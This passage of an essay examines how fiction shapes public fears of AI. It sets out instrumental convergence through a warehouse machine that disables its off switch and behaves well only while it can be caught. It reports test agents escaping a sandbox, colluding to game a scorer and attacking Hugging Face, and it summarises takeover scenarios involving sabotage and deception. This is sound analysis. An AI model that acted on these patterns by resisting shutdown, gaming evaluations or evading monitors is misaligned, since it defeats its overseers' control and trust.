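Some of the psychology Yudkowsky relies on is also now in doubt. He reasons that if a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's estimates, a two-hour film could do far more damage. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known experiments on priming, which makes his claim that films harm people's judgement less secure. His point about evidence still holds, because an invented event proves nothing whether or not it influences anybody.

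Fiction can also give people an excuse to dismiss AI risk. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece in the London business newspaper City AM, begins with HAL and ends by calling an AI rebellion "just science fiction". The writer discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paper clips, then asks why any creation would want to destroy its creator. Bostrom's machine harms people because they need the resources it uses for paper clips, not because it wants to destroy its creator. The writer has responded to a film plot instead of Bostrom's argument, which is the mistake Yudkowsky describes, although one column can't show how common it is.

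Javorsky says that people tend to imagine a powerful AI as a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real systems have "no malevolence". The Future of Life Institute also warns that people who think the danger depends on malice will find none in a real system and conclude that it is safe.

### Why a dangerous machine needs no malice

Instrumental convergence is the main argument that a machine could be dangerous without malice. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will*.

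Suppose a company gives a machine the single goal of counting the stock in a warehouse by morning. The machine compares all the plans it can generate and chooses the one most likely to succeed. If nobody interferes, it has a 90% chance of finishing. But there is a 20% chance that the night manager will switch it off, so its overall chance is 80% of 90%, or 72%.

If the machine has a sure way to disable the switch, its chance of finishing goes back up to 90%, so it chooses the plan that includes doing so. It avoids being turned off because it couldn't count stock while off, even though nobody has told it to survive and it places no value on its own existence.

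The same reasoning applies to resources. If a second computer would raise the chance of finishing from 90% to 95%, the machine has a reason to get one. If the company won't provide one, the machine has a reason to take one from elsewhere. It would also try to keep its goal, as Bostrom expects of intelligent agents in general.

Almost any other goal would give the same results. A machine trying to cure a disease or win a lawsuit is also less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off, and more likely to if it has extra money and computers. Machines with very different final goals therefore *converge* on similar intermediate ones, which are *instrumental* because they are only means to something else. People may get hurt because they are in the way or because they need the resources the machine takes.

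Tampering with the switch also carries a risk for the machine, because the manager might catch it and turn it off at once. If the chance of this is 10%, the machine's chance of finishing is 90% of 90%, or 81%, which is still better than the 72% it gets by leaving the switch alone. If the chance of being caught is 30%, its chance of finishing falls to 63%, and it does better by leaving the switch alone. The dividing line is 20%, the same as the chance that the manager would have switched it off anyway. A machine could therefore behave well while people can easily catch it and stop doing so once they can't, so its good record would be very little evidence of how it would behave later.

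The warehouse machine can disable its switch without hatred, fear or consciousness. It needs enough information about its situation to take the switch into account, but it can use that information without having experiences, just as a chess program defends its queen without feeling anything about it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it fights back, so viewers could easily think that a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. The warehouse machine becomes dangerous once it can find a plan for disabling the switch and carry it out.

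The argument shows that a machine would have a reason to resist, but other reasons could outweigh it. The company could give the machine a goal that counts interference with the manager as a failure, though such a goal is hard to write without loopholes. A machine with a short, easy job would also gain very little from extra computers. Critics add that real AI systems don't pursue one goal nearly this consistently, because training leaves them with a mixture of habits. People have to look at what a particular system does to find out how well the argument describes it.

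### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents, which are programs that can work without a person directing each step, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges that the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

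Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own report (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat in the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

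METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for login details or shared infrastructure. Early news reports had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers, which was only part of the explanation.

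Much of this would suit a film. Machines escaped confinement, organised themselves without permission and attacked an outside company. A Guardian article reproduced in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call* adds that they continued for a weekend, seemingly without anyone at OpenAI noticing. The message board also has a precedent in fiction, since Colossus starts by asking for a link to another computer. AsiaOne's *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026) opens by remarking that James Cameron "did warn us".

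The 700 machines attacked a company to find out how their test was being scored, which is an unlikely motive for a film. The investigators found only rare signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, although the agents worked hard to deceive the scorer. Nothing in the findings resembles Skynet's decision to exterminate people.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn more about the scoring. This is unlike anything Skynet would do, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, under which survival is useful only while it serves the goal. The agents' interest in login details and infrastructure also fits the argument, because these resources could help with many tasks.

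The incident still only partly supports the argument. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the models for high scores, so they learned to get them by any method that worked. The investigators' evidence about motives also comes from what the agents wrote while working, which may not reveal everything that influenced their behaviour, and nearly all of that evidence covers a single week.

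Even so, the incident makes it harder to argue that fear of losing control belongs to science fiction. Bory and colleagues treat conflict between humans and machines as a theme of strong narratives, which are about an AI that doesn't exist. OpenAI's agents were real systems working on a narrow technical test, so a factual account of what they did is a weak narrative by Bory and colleagues' definition, yet it includes machines escaping from human control. The Royal Society's estimate of decades or centuries also looks too confident for this fear, though it may still be right about others.

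Those who worry about exaggeration can fairly reply that this was a security breach at one company. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion, and it led to nothing like the wars in these stories. The breach's importance depends largely on what people think more capable agents would do in the same position. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot".

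The incident supports fairly well the complaint that films teach people to look for the wrong signs. Anyone watching for a hostile machine would have seen nothing alarming in an agent that was trying to improve its score. But the films don't seem to have stopped journalists from understanding this. The Guardian article says that the models "were not evil Terminators" and calls the affair "almost chilling in its banality". The Irish Times' *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (2026) grants that the agent was no Arnold Schwarzenegger "in a leather jacket wielding a shotgun", but warns that another agent will certainly break out. In 2018, the Royal Society suggested that researchers could do something similar. They could start from a famous story and use its implausible parts to explain the real technology, though this only works with readers who already know the story.

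## The view that these stories warn and prepare the public

A film can misrepresent a technology and still leave people better prepared for it. Someone who grew up on *The Terminator* may have absurd ideas about robots, but may also rightly think it unwise to let a computer control nuclear weapons. People who defend alarming stories mostly argue this way, and care less about whether the machines are realistic than about what audiences do afterwards.

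### Prophecies that prevent themselves

The science fiction writer David Brin uses the term *self-preventing prophecy* for a story that frightens enough people into stopping what it describes. His main example is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). His 1999 essay *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* suggests that the world escaped Orwell's future partly because millions of readers became determined to resist anything like Big Brother. Brin also thinks *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* helped warn people about accidental nuclear war. He told the South China Morning Post that the film *Soylent Green* (1973) "recruited millions of environmentalists".

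Brin argues that leaders deceive themselves and miss their own mistakes, so a society does better when other people are free to point them out. A frightening novel lets people criticize a mistake before anyone has made it. But the audience has to be able to act on the warning. Orwell's readers in Britain and America could vote and protest, unlike his characters.

The theory is very hard to test, because Brin can credit the story if the disaster doesn't happen and say that people ignored it if it does. He claims only that Orwell "may have helped", and complains that nobody compiles lists of the disasters people have narrowly avoided. Such a list would help, but it would also have to include warnings that failed and dangers people avoided without any novel. Orwell's readers also had real dictatorships to worry about. Another of Brin's examples, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), is non-fiction,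 so its success is weak evidence of what novels can do.

An essay in Gizmodo about the novelist Michael Crichton distinguishes useful cautionary tales from "cookie-cutter dystopias", which offer only clichés. A useful warning presumably has to show a mistake that people could avoid. *Colossus* does this, because the computer's builders could have kept the ability to overrule it.

James Cameron says *The Terminator* was a warning about AI. In 2023, an interviewer asked him whether he shared the fear that AI could cause human extinction. "I warned you guys in 1984! And you didn't listen," he replied, according to GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI*. He said the biggest danger was using AI in weapons. He expected an arms race in which each side builds such weapons because the other will, and battles too fast for people to intervene. He later told *Rolling Stone* that there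 was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combined AI with weapons, including nuclear ones, as Winter Is Coming reports.

Cameron says he foresaw the danger but nobody listened. His warning is also clearer in the interview than in the film, which is mostly about a killing machine chasing one woman. But the film gave people the word "Skynet", which lets them refer to an uncontrollable military computer without explaining the idea, much as "Big Brother" does for surveillance. The disadvantage is that the word also reminds people of the rest of the plot, including the hatred and the robots.

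### Stories written to explain AI risk

Some of the people most worried about AI now write fiction about it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team inside a technology company. The team builds an AI called Prometheus, which is very good at designing better AI, and keeps it disconnected from the internet. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs. It then makes animated films, designs products that the team sells through other companies, and runs news channels that people come to trust. The team uses the money and influence to change politics in one country after another, until an alliance it controls effectively serves as a world government.

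Tegmark's tale shows how a machine confined to a building could give its owners power over the world through ordinary business and politics, without a robot army. The owners remain in charge, but everyone else has lost control without knowing it. Later in the book, Tegmark describes how the machine, Prometheus, might escape, for example by imitating the dead wife of one of its keepers. He also sets out a dozen possible long-term futures and asks readers which they would prefer. He uses the tale to start a discussion rather than to forecast what will happen.

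AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much more ambitious. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team says its goal is predictive accuracy. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again.

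In the story, an American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2027 its systems can do nearly all the coding, and China steals one of them. Each system helps to build the next, and within about a year the newest are superintelligent. The staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

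The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and the AI designs its successor to serve its own goals. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that seems to end the arms race, but neither has the goals its builders wanted. They build a robot economy that can run without people, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and has just enough time to make it work.

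Competition drives the plot, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, but here the AI also deceives people. In Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. He thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that readers are more likely to finish it. A scenario also gives critics specific events to dispute.

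Lifland also says the team learned from the writing. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which the world had long enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. The slowdown ending they published depends partly on luck. In an abstract argument, they could have skipped over the political difficulty with a phrase such as "governments coordinate". But a writer's failure to imagine an agreement is only weak evidence that governments couldn't reach one.

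A 2025 column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, described the project as essentially "rigorously researched" science fiction. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team was trying to guess what would happen. That purpose does differ from that of most fiction, but it doesn't guarantee that the guess is right.

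Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make no such claim for the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which reasons in strings of numbers that people can't easily read, and sets it to work on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable develops its own aims, escapes and gathers resources. Eventually it causes a pandemic with an engineered disease that gives people cancer, and humanity dies out.

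Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story to show how an AI could go from a routine task to exterminating humanity without anyone asking it to harm people. Sable's preferences are strange rather than cruel, so the story dramatizes instrumental convergence. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They could have had Sable become superintelligent almost at once, but readers would have had much less to follow, so the demands of drama shaped this story too.

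The website also states that the story "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's older complaint about people who treat invented events as evidence. Critics think the book relies on its stories more than Yudkowsky and Soares say. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, objects that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables, where a reader would expect evidence.

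### Stories of good futures

Warnings show people what to avoid but not what to aim for. Brin (2016) argues in *Sci Fi Warnings and Optimism* that people need both pessimism and optimism to make a better world. The Future of Life Institute has offered prizes for hopeful models of the future because it is concerned that there are too few.

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest had a prize fund of $100,000. Entrants had to describe a good future in 2045, when AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years. They had to write two short stories about a day in that world, answer a set of questions about how it worked, and supply a timeline of how it came about. The timeline was the most demanding requirement because entrants could not simply start with a happy society and leave out the politics.

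The institute has also paid for warnings. In 2024 it ran a contest for works that explained the risks of superintelligence, and it gave the main prize to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, in which television writers try to work out how a superintelligence could be the villain of their series.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". Detail is more useful in a plan than in a forecast because it lets readers find missing steps. One reader objected that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies.

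### Why detail persuades and makes a story less likely

Yudkowsky's point that every added detail makes a story less likely applies to these scenarios too. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who finds each step believable could still think the whole story will probably happen.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people make a more basic mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the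 second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Experts, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine, and a good scenario supplies many such reasons.

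The mistake became much less common when Tversky and Kahneman asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. Readers might therefore judge a scenario's likelihood better if they imagine 100 possible futures and ask how many would match it exactly.

The writers of these scenarios know about the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Resources for Part II* that each choice in a story can seem plausible without the whole story being likely. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan that his team gave the particular goals of its AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks there is less than a 50% chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone after a takeover, as it does in the race ending, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

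A realistic scenario has to include some unlikely events, even though the writer will almost certainly choose the wrong ones. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who chose the most likely outcome for every month would leave such events out, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

The main reply to the objection is that a scenario illustrates a class of outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story arbitrarily follows one of many routes that Sable, the AI in the story, could take to the same end. If a pandemic didn't work, they argue, Sable would try something else. When the video channel AI in Context retold the story in 40 minutes, it changed or removed several plot points but kept the ending.

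If six of the steps in the ten-step example are details with substitutes that work equally well, and only four are essential, the chance of reaching the ending would be 41% (four steps at 80% each). The chance of the exact story would still be 11%. So the disagreement is mostly about which steps have substitutes.

The choice of weapon probably does. But Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and whether an AI with the wrong ones could actually defeat humanity. Every version of Sable's story depends on the same answers to those two, so inventing more routes doesn't make the ending more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and say that such stories usually make the AI too obedient or too weak. The exercise is fair,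 but the result depends as much on the writer's imagination as on what is likely to happen.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, people can check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

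AI 2027 predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was slightly higher, at about $20 billion. It also depicted one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the gap between the leading American companies appeared to be two months at most.

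Progress looked worst on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the plot. An article in Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors had put this at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mainly because his team had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. He thought the rate of improvement since then had been close to what they expected.

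In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some of that increase may come from a change of method, because the project dropped some older predictions, including the software test. It also recorded a clear miss, having seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI research by the middle of 2026, as happens in the story. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, where the survey it used showed no progress. The project suspects that it chose a poor measure, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that warnings are spreading.

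Much of the discussion of *AI 2027* has been about its title. The authors chose 2027 as roughly the most likely single year, though their median estimates were later, and in November 2025 they added a note to correct misunderstandings about this. Lifland told Filan that the story got far more attention than he had expected, but that he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote.

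The authors graded their own work, though they published the figures behind it. Their results also cover only the part of the story that was easier to predict. *AI 2027* says that the forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts called it two stories, one in which things continue fairly normally and one in which everything suddenly changes. An AI industry that grows at 80% of the predicted speed is good evidence for the first story, but very little evidence about whether a later AI would deceive its builders or what it would do with people once it no longer needed them.

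## The view that these stories mirror society and change few minds

Some writers doubt that AI fiction is about machines, that it affects what audiences think, or both, though its critics and defenders mostly accept both claims. Some argue that robot stories are really about people, especially workers, slaves and employers. Others argue that films change few minds because audiences can tell a film from a forecast.

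People often claim both that these stories mirror society and that they change few minds, but either claim could be true without the other. A story that is really about slavery might still make viewers afraid of computers, and a story that really is about computers might change no viewer's opinion.

### Robots as workers and slaves

Čapek told his London critics, who according to Seton Hill University included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, that men interested him more than Robots. But Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* also quotes him telling the Saturday Review that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". He was describing mass production, which he thought had to run faster and faster because stopping it would ruin thousands of people, so his warning was at least partly about an industry.

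Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* summarises the plot as a labour dispute in which the Robots realise they are being exploited, form unions and rise up. This reading explains the factory and the shareholders well, but not Radius's wish to rule people. The computer scientist Stepney (2019) declines to discuss whether the Robots are metaphors and treats them as physical robots. Nothing in the play requires readers to choose between the two interpretations.

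*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes several studies that found similar themes in later stories. Lisa Meinecke and Laura Voss argue that fiction presents robots as ideal workers, efficient, tireless and obedient, which raises the question of what human work is worth. Luke Goode describes a recurring plot in which AI must either serve people or enslave them. Paula Murphy surveys the main films decade by decade from the 1950s and concludes that they are less about machines than about how people define themselves and what they fear.

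Robots could be dangerous even if the fear of them began as a fear of slaves or workers. Slave owners were right to expect revolts, because enslaved people wanted to be free, and in Haiti their revolt succeeded. A machine may not want freedom, so this history is a good reason to doubt the motive that many stories give their robots. But instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to resent anyone, so the history doesn't weaken that argument.

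### Fear of companies

Ted Chiang, who wrote the story about the metahumans, thinks the fear of superintelligence is mostly about business. In his essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already behave like this. They pursue one goal, grow as fast as they can and try to destroy their competitors. He says a superintelligence could just as easily be a mathematician proving theorems that nobody understands, but people in Silicon Valley imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism".

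Chiang also thinks the strawberry picker lacks *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Most adults can do this. The people who run corporations can too, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang believes the executives' fears of AI are sincere but reflect their own attitude to competition. He doesn't accuse them of inventing the danger to distract people from their own conduct, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was complacent about AI.

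Chiang later made a broader claim to the journalist Ezra Klein, that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He meant that people fear how companies will use technology against them, whereas his essay argued that executives fear a machine that resembles themselves. Klein (2023) returned to the remark in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* and added that people also have plenty to fear from governments with AI. The British survey by Cave and colleagues only partly supports Chiang's broader claim, since alienation worried people as much as obsolescence did.

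Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay on his blog Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and a superintelligence could both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. But he says this resemblance doesn't show that the AI is imaginary, just as the resemblance of fusion power plants to stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. He also disputes the history, because Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the argument before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. The billionaires' psychology can therefore explain at most why they found the argument convincing, not where it came from.

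Alexander's remarks about Facebook also weaken the argument from insight. Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could similarly understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still keep planting them, because its goal is to grow strawberries. Chiang says much the same about corporations, whose managers have insight but don't use it.

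Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, which he considers dangerous, so comparing AI to it doesn't make AI look safe. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that the fears don't necessarily "reflect a real threat". That claim needs a separate argument, which he offered in a later New Yorker essay. There he examined the idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves and found it less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

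Chiang gave a better defence of his position to Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*. He imagines an AI that is better than humans at getting things done and does exactly what its owner says, and he wouldn't want ExxonMobil to have it. He then imagines an AI that does what is best for the world whatever its owner says, and doubts that any company would buy it. Chiang asks whether making AI share human values is a new technical problem or only part of the old problem of building a good society.

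He is right that obedience isn't enough, and Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. But the ExxonMobil example assumes that engineers can already make a very capable AI do exactly what its owner says. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that both problems are real, because OpenAI deliberately relaxed its models' safeguards but nobody there decided on the attack.

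People can also hold both worries at once. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* introduces an article for the socialist magazine and criticizes the left for not engaging seriously with AI and for giving up a chance to influence the technology.

### Who is replaced, and by whom

If robot stories are about people, the race of their machines matters. Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that the English-speaking West overwhelmingly imagines intelligent machines as White. White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and voice HAL and Samantha. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that viewers do see race in robots. They coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of White or Black people and asked participants what race it was. Across the experiments, between 53% and 70% gave the matching race, and no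 more than 20% said the question didn't apply.

Cave and Dihal suggest that intelligent machines are portrayed as White because the culture producing these stories associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so White writers who imagine a being superior to themselves imagine a superior White person. Even *Blade Runner*, which Cave and Dihal consider clearly modelled on stories of slave rebellion, has White actors as the rebels. They don't think this can be fully explained by White film-makers making everything White by default, because the same culture gave its alien invaders East Asian features, as with Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*.

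Cave and Dihal also note that advertisements for household robots show White families at leisure, without the women of colour who often do such families' housework now. Public debate about automation concentrates on the jobs of lawyers, doctors and other professionals, although Cave and Dihal expect marginalised groups to suffer more. Fiction is less one-sided. Vonnegut's machinist loses his job before the engineers do, and factory workers smash the Robots in *R.U.R.*

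Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's whole argument because AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This is a fair description of the technology, but their argument is about how AI is depicted. A better objection is that Hollywood gave White actors most leading roles of every kind for decades. Showing that AI is a special case would require comparing AI roles with other leading roles, and Cave and Dihal offer examples instead of a count. Kyoko, the second robot in *Ex Machina*, is an exception to the pattern because she has East Asian features, but she is a silent servant, which rather supports their point about status.

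Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, accepts much of the argument but wants it to cover gender and the different ways stories portray whiteness. Cave and Dihal agree in their reply that portrayals vary and that many explore subjects unrelated to technology, such as motherhood or mortality.

Cave and Dihal believe the stories both mirror society and change it. They argue that portraying machines as White passes on the association between whiteness and intelligence, and could affect who applies for jobs in technology and whom companies hire. They haven't tested this on audiences, and they say it needs further investigation.

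### Whether other cultures have other fears

If stories mirror the societies that produce them, societies with different histories should tell different stories and perhaps fear different things. Cave and Dihal edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a book on this question with chapters on many countries. In one chapter, the philosopher Bing Song argues that Chinese thinkers are less alarmed by the prospect of a superior machine because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought separates human beings less sharply from the rest of nature. This may be true of philosophers, but it is weak evidence about ordinary Chinese cinema-goers, who have also seen Hollywood films.

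Researchers dispute the most familiar contrast, between a fearful West and a Japan that loves robots. People usually explain it by the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits, and by friendly characters such as Doraemon and Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries. The Americans had the most positive attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries.

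*Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but in tests of automatic associations, both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The researchers think that economics and government policy, among other things, explain Japan's use of robots better than affection for them does. The stories also don't divide neatly into friendly Japanese robots and hostile American ones. Tezuka's comics include robots who rebel because people mistreat them, and American children grew up loving R2-D2.

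Differences within a country may matter as much. In a British study of attitudes to new technology, only one focus group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). They mentioned science fiction in which machines recognise people on sight, and immediately connected it with the suspicion they had faced since 11 September 2001. Participants in other groups had seen similar films without making that connection.

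### Audiences who know that fiction is fiction

Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger conducted that study after noticing that scholars often assert that science fiction influences the public without asking people about it. For *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), they held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology, but not AI.

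The participants named more than 40 books and films, but fiction does not seem to have been the main cause of their fears. They worried least about nanotechnology, the technology they connected most closely with fiction, which many knew only from programmes such as *Star Trek*. They worried most about modified crops, although they had trouble naming any fiction about these crops and some resorted to *Jack and the Beanstalk*. They distrusted the companies behind the crops, remembered earlier food scares and felt that nobody had given them a choice.

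When participants did take a frightening film seriously, they usually justified this by citing real events, such as the thalidomide disaster, the atomic bomb or the invasion of Iraq. Only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original and blink at the same moment. They asked scientists to educate them, because films were their only source of information.

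These results are good evidence that science fiction doesn't make people afraid of new technology in general, but weaker evidence that it changes few minds. The three technologies differed in many other ways, including how much hostile news coverage each had received. Participants also treated fictional hopes and fears differently. They laughed at swarms of murderous tiny robots but found tiny medical robots plausible, and several thought that *Star Trek* had predicted mobile phones. Fiction seems to have made some of them more optimistic. It also supplied much of their picture of nanotechnology, even if it didn't make them more afraid of it.

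Most participants said that frightening films didn't influence them but might influence children or less mature viewers. Hughes and Kitzinger warn against taking such statements at face value, since people may be trying to appear sensible. People who say they believe nothing in the newspapers often go on to rely on them.

Kitzinger (2010), in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, examined the scientists and policymakers who blame science fiction for public resistance. As Pintér explains, she argues that the accusation gives them an alibi because it lets them dismiss people's concerns without debating them. Greely (2023), in *Science fiction and ELSI*, comes close to the view Kitzinger opposes, writing that fiction's need for conflict can unfairly turn the public against innovations. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (Smallman, 2017) offers another explanation for the disagreement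 between experts and the public. Smallman compared ten years of British public debates with expert reports and found that the public broadly supported new science but saw its risks as unpredictable and unavoidable, while experts thought more research could make the risks manageable. People could easily reach the public's view from experience rather than from films.

Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar that "science fiction is not to blame" for people treating chatbots as conscious beings. She was not discussing fear of an AI takeover. But she also said that stories have always shaped the world and the people in it, and that companies design chatbot personalities with existing AI stories in mind.

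A story can express an old fear and still spread it. Prejudice against East Asians existed long before Ming the Merciless, but *Flash Gordon* carried it to children who may not have met it elsewhere. Kitzinger could reply that a fear spreads only if audiences accept it, and that her participants accepted or rejected fictional fears according to what they already knew from the news and their own lives. But acceptance isn't always deliberate. Someone who knows that the shark in *Jaws* is mechanical may still feel nervous about swimming. Focus groups are poorly suited to detecting this effect because people may not notice it in themselves. This is one reason to use experiments such as Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's on attitudes to "killer robots".

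## Evidence on whether fiction changes how much people fear AI

The political scientists Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to find out whether films affect public opinion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons reply that the campaigners are using films to scare the public. Both sides assume that the films have an effect. Young and Carpenter describe their results in Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

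Young and Carpenter first tested whether people disliked military robots more when the question called them "killer robots". They also asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked for their opinion on the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people hostile to military robots, the first half should have been more hostile. Neither the name nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole.

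This is fairly good evidence that campaigners did not create the opposition by choosing a frightening name, but weaker evidence about the effect of films. With two groups of 500, a difference of less than about six percentage points is hard to tell from chance, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Young and Carpenter also tested only the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen. Someone who has known about the Terminator for 30 years may have formed an opinion of armed robots long ago that one more mention would hardly change.

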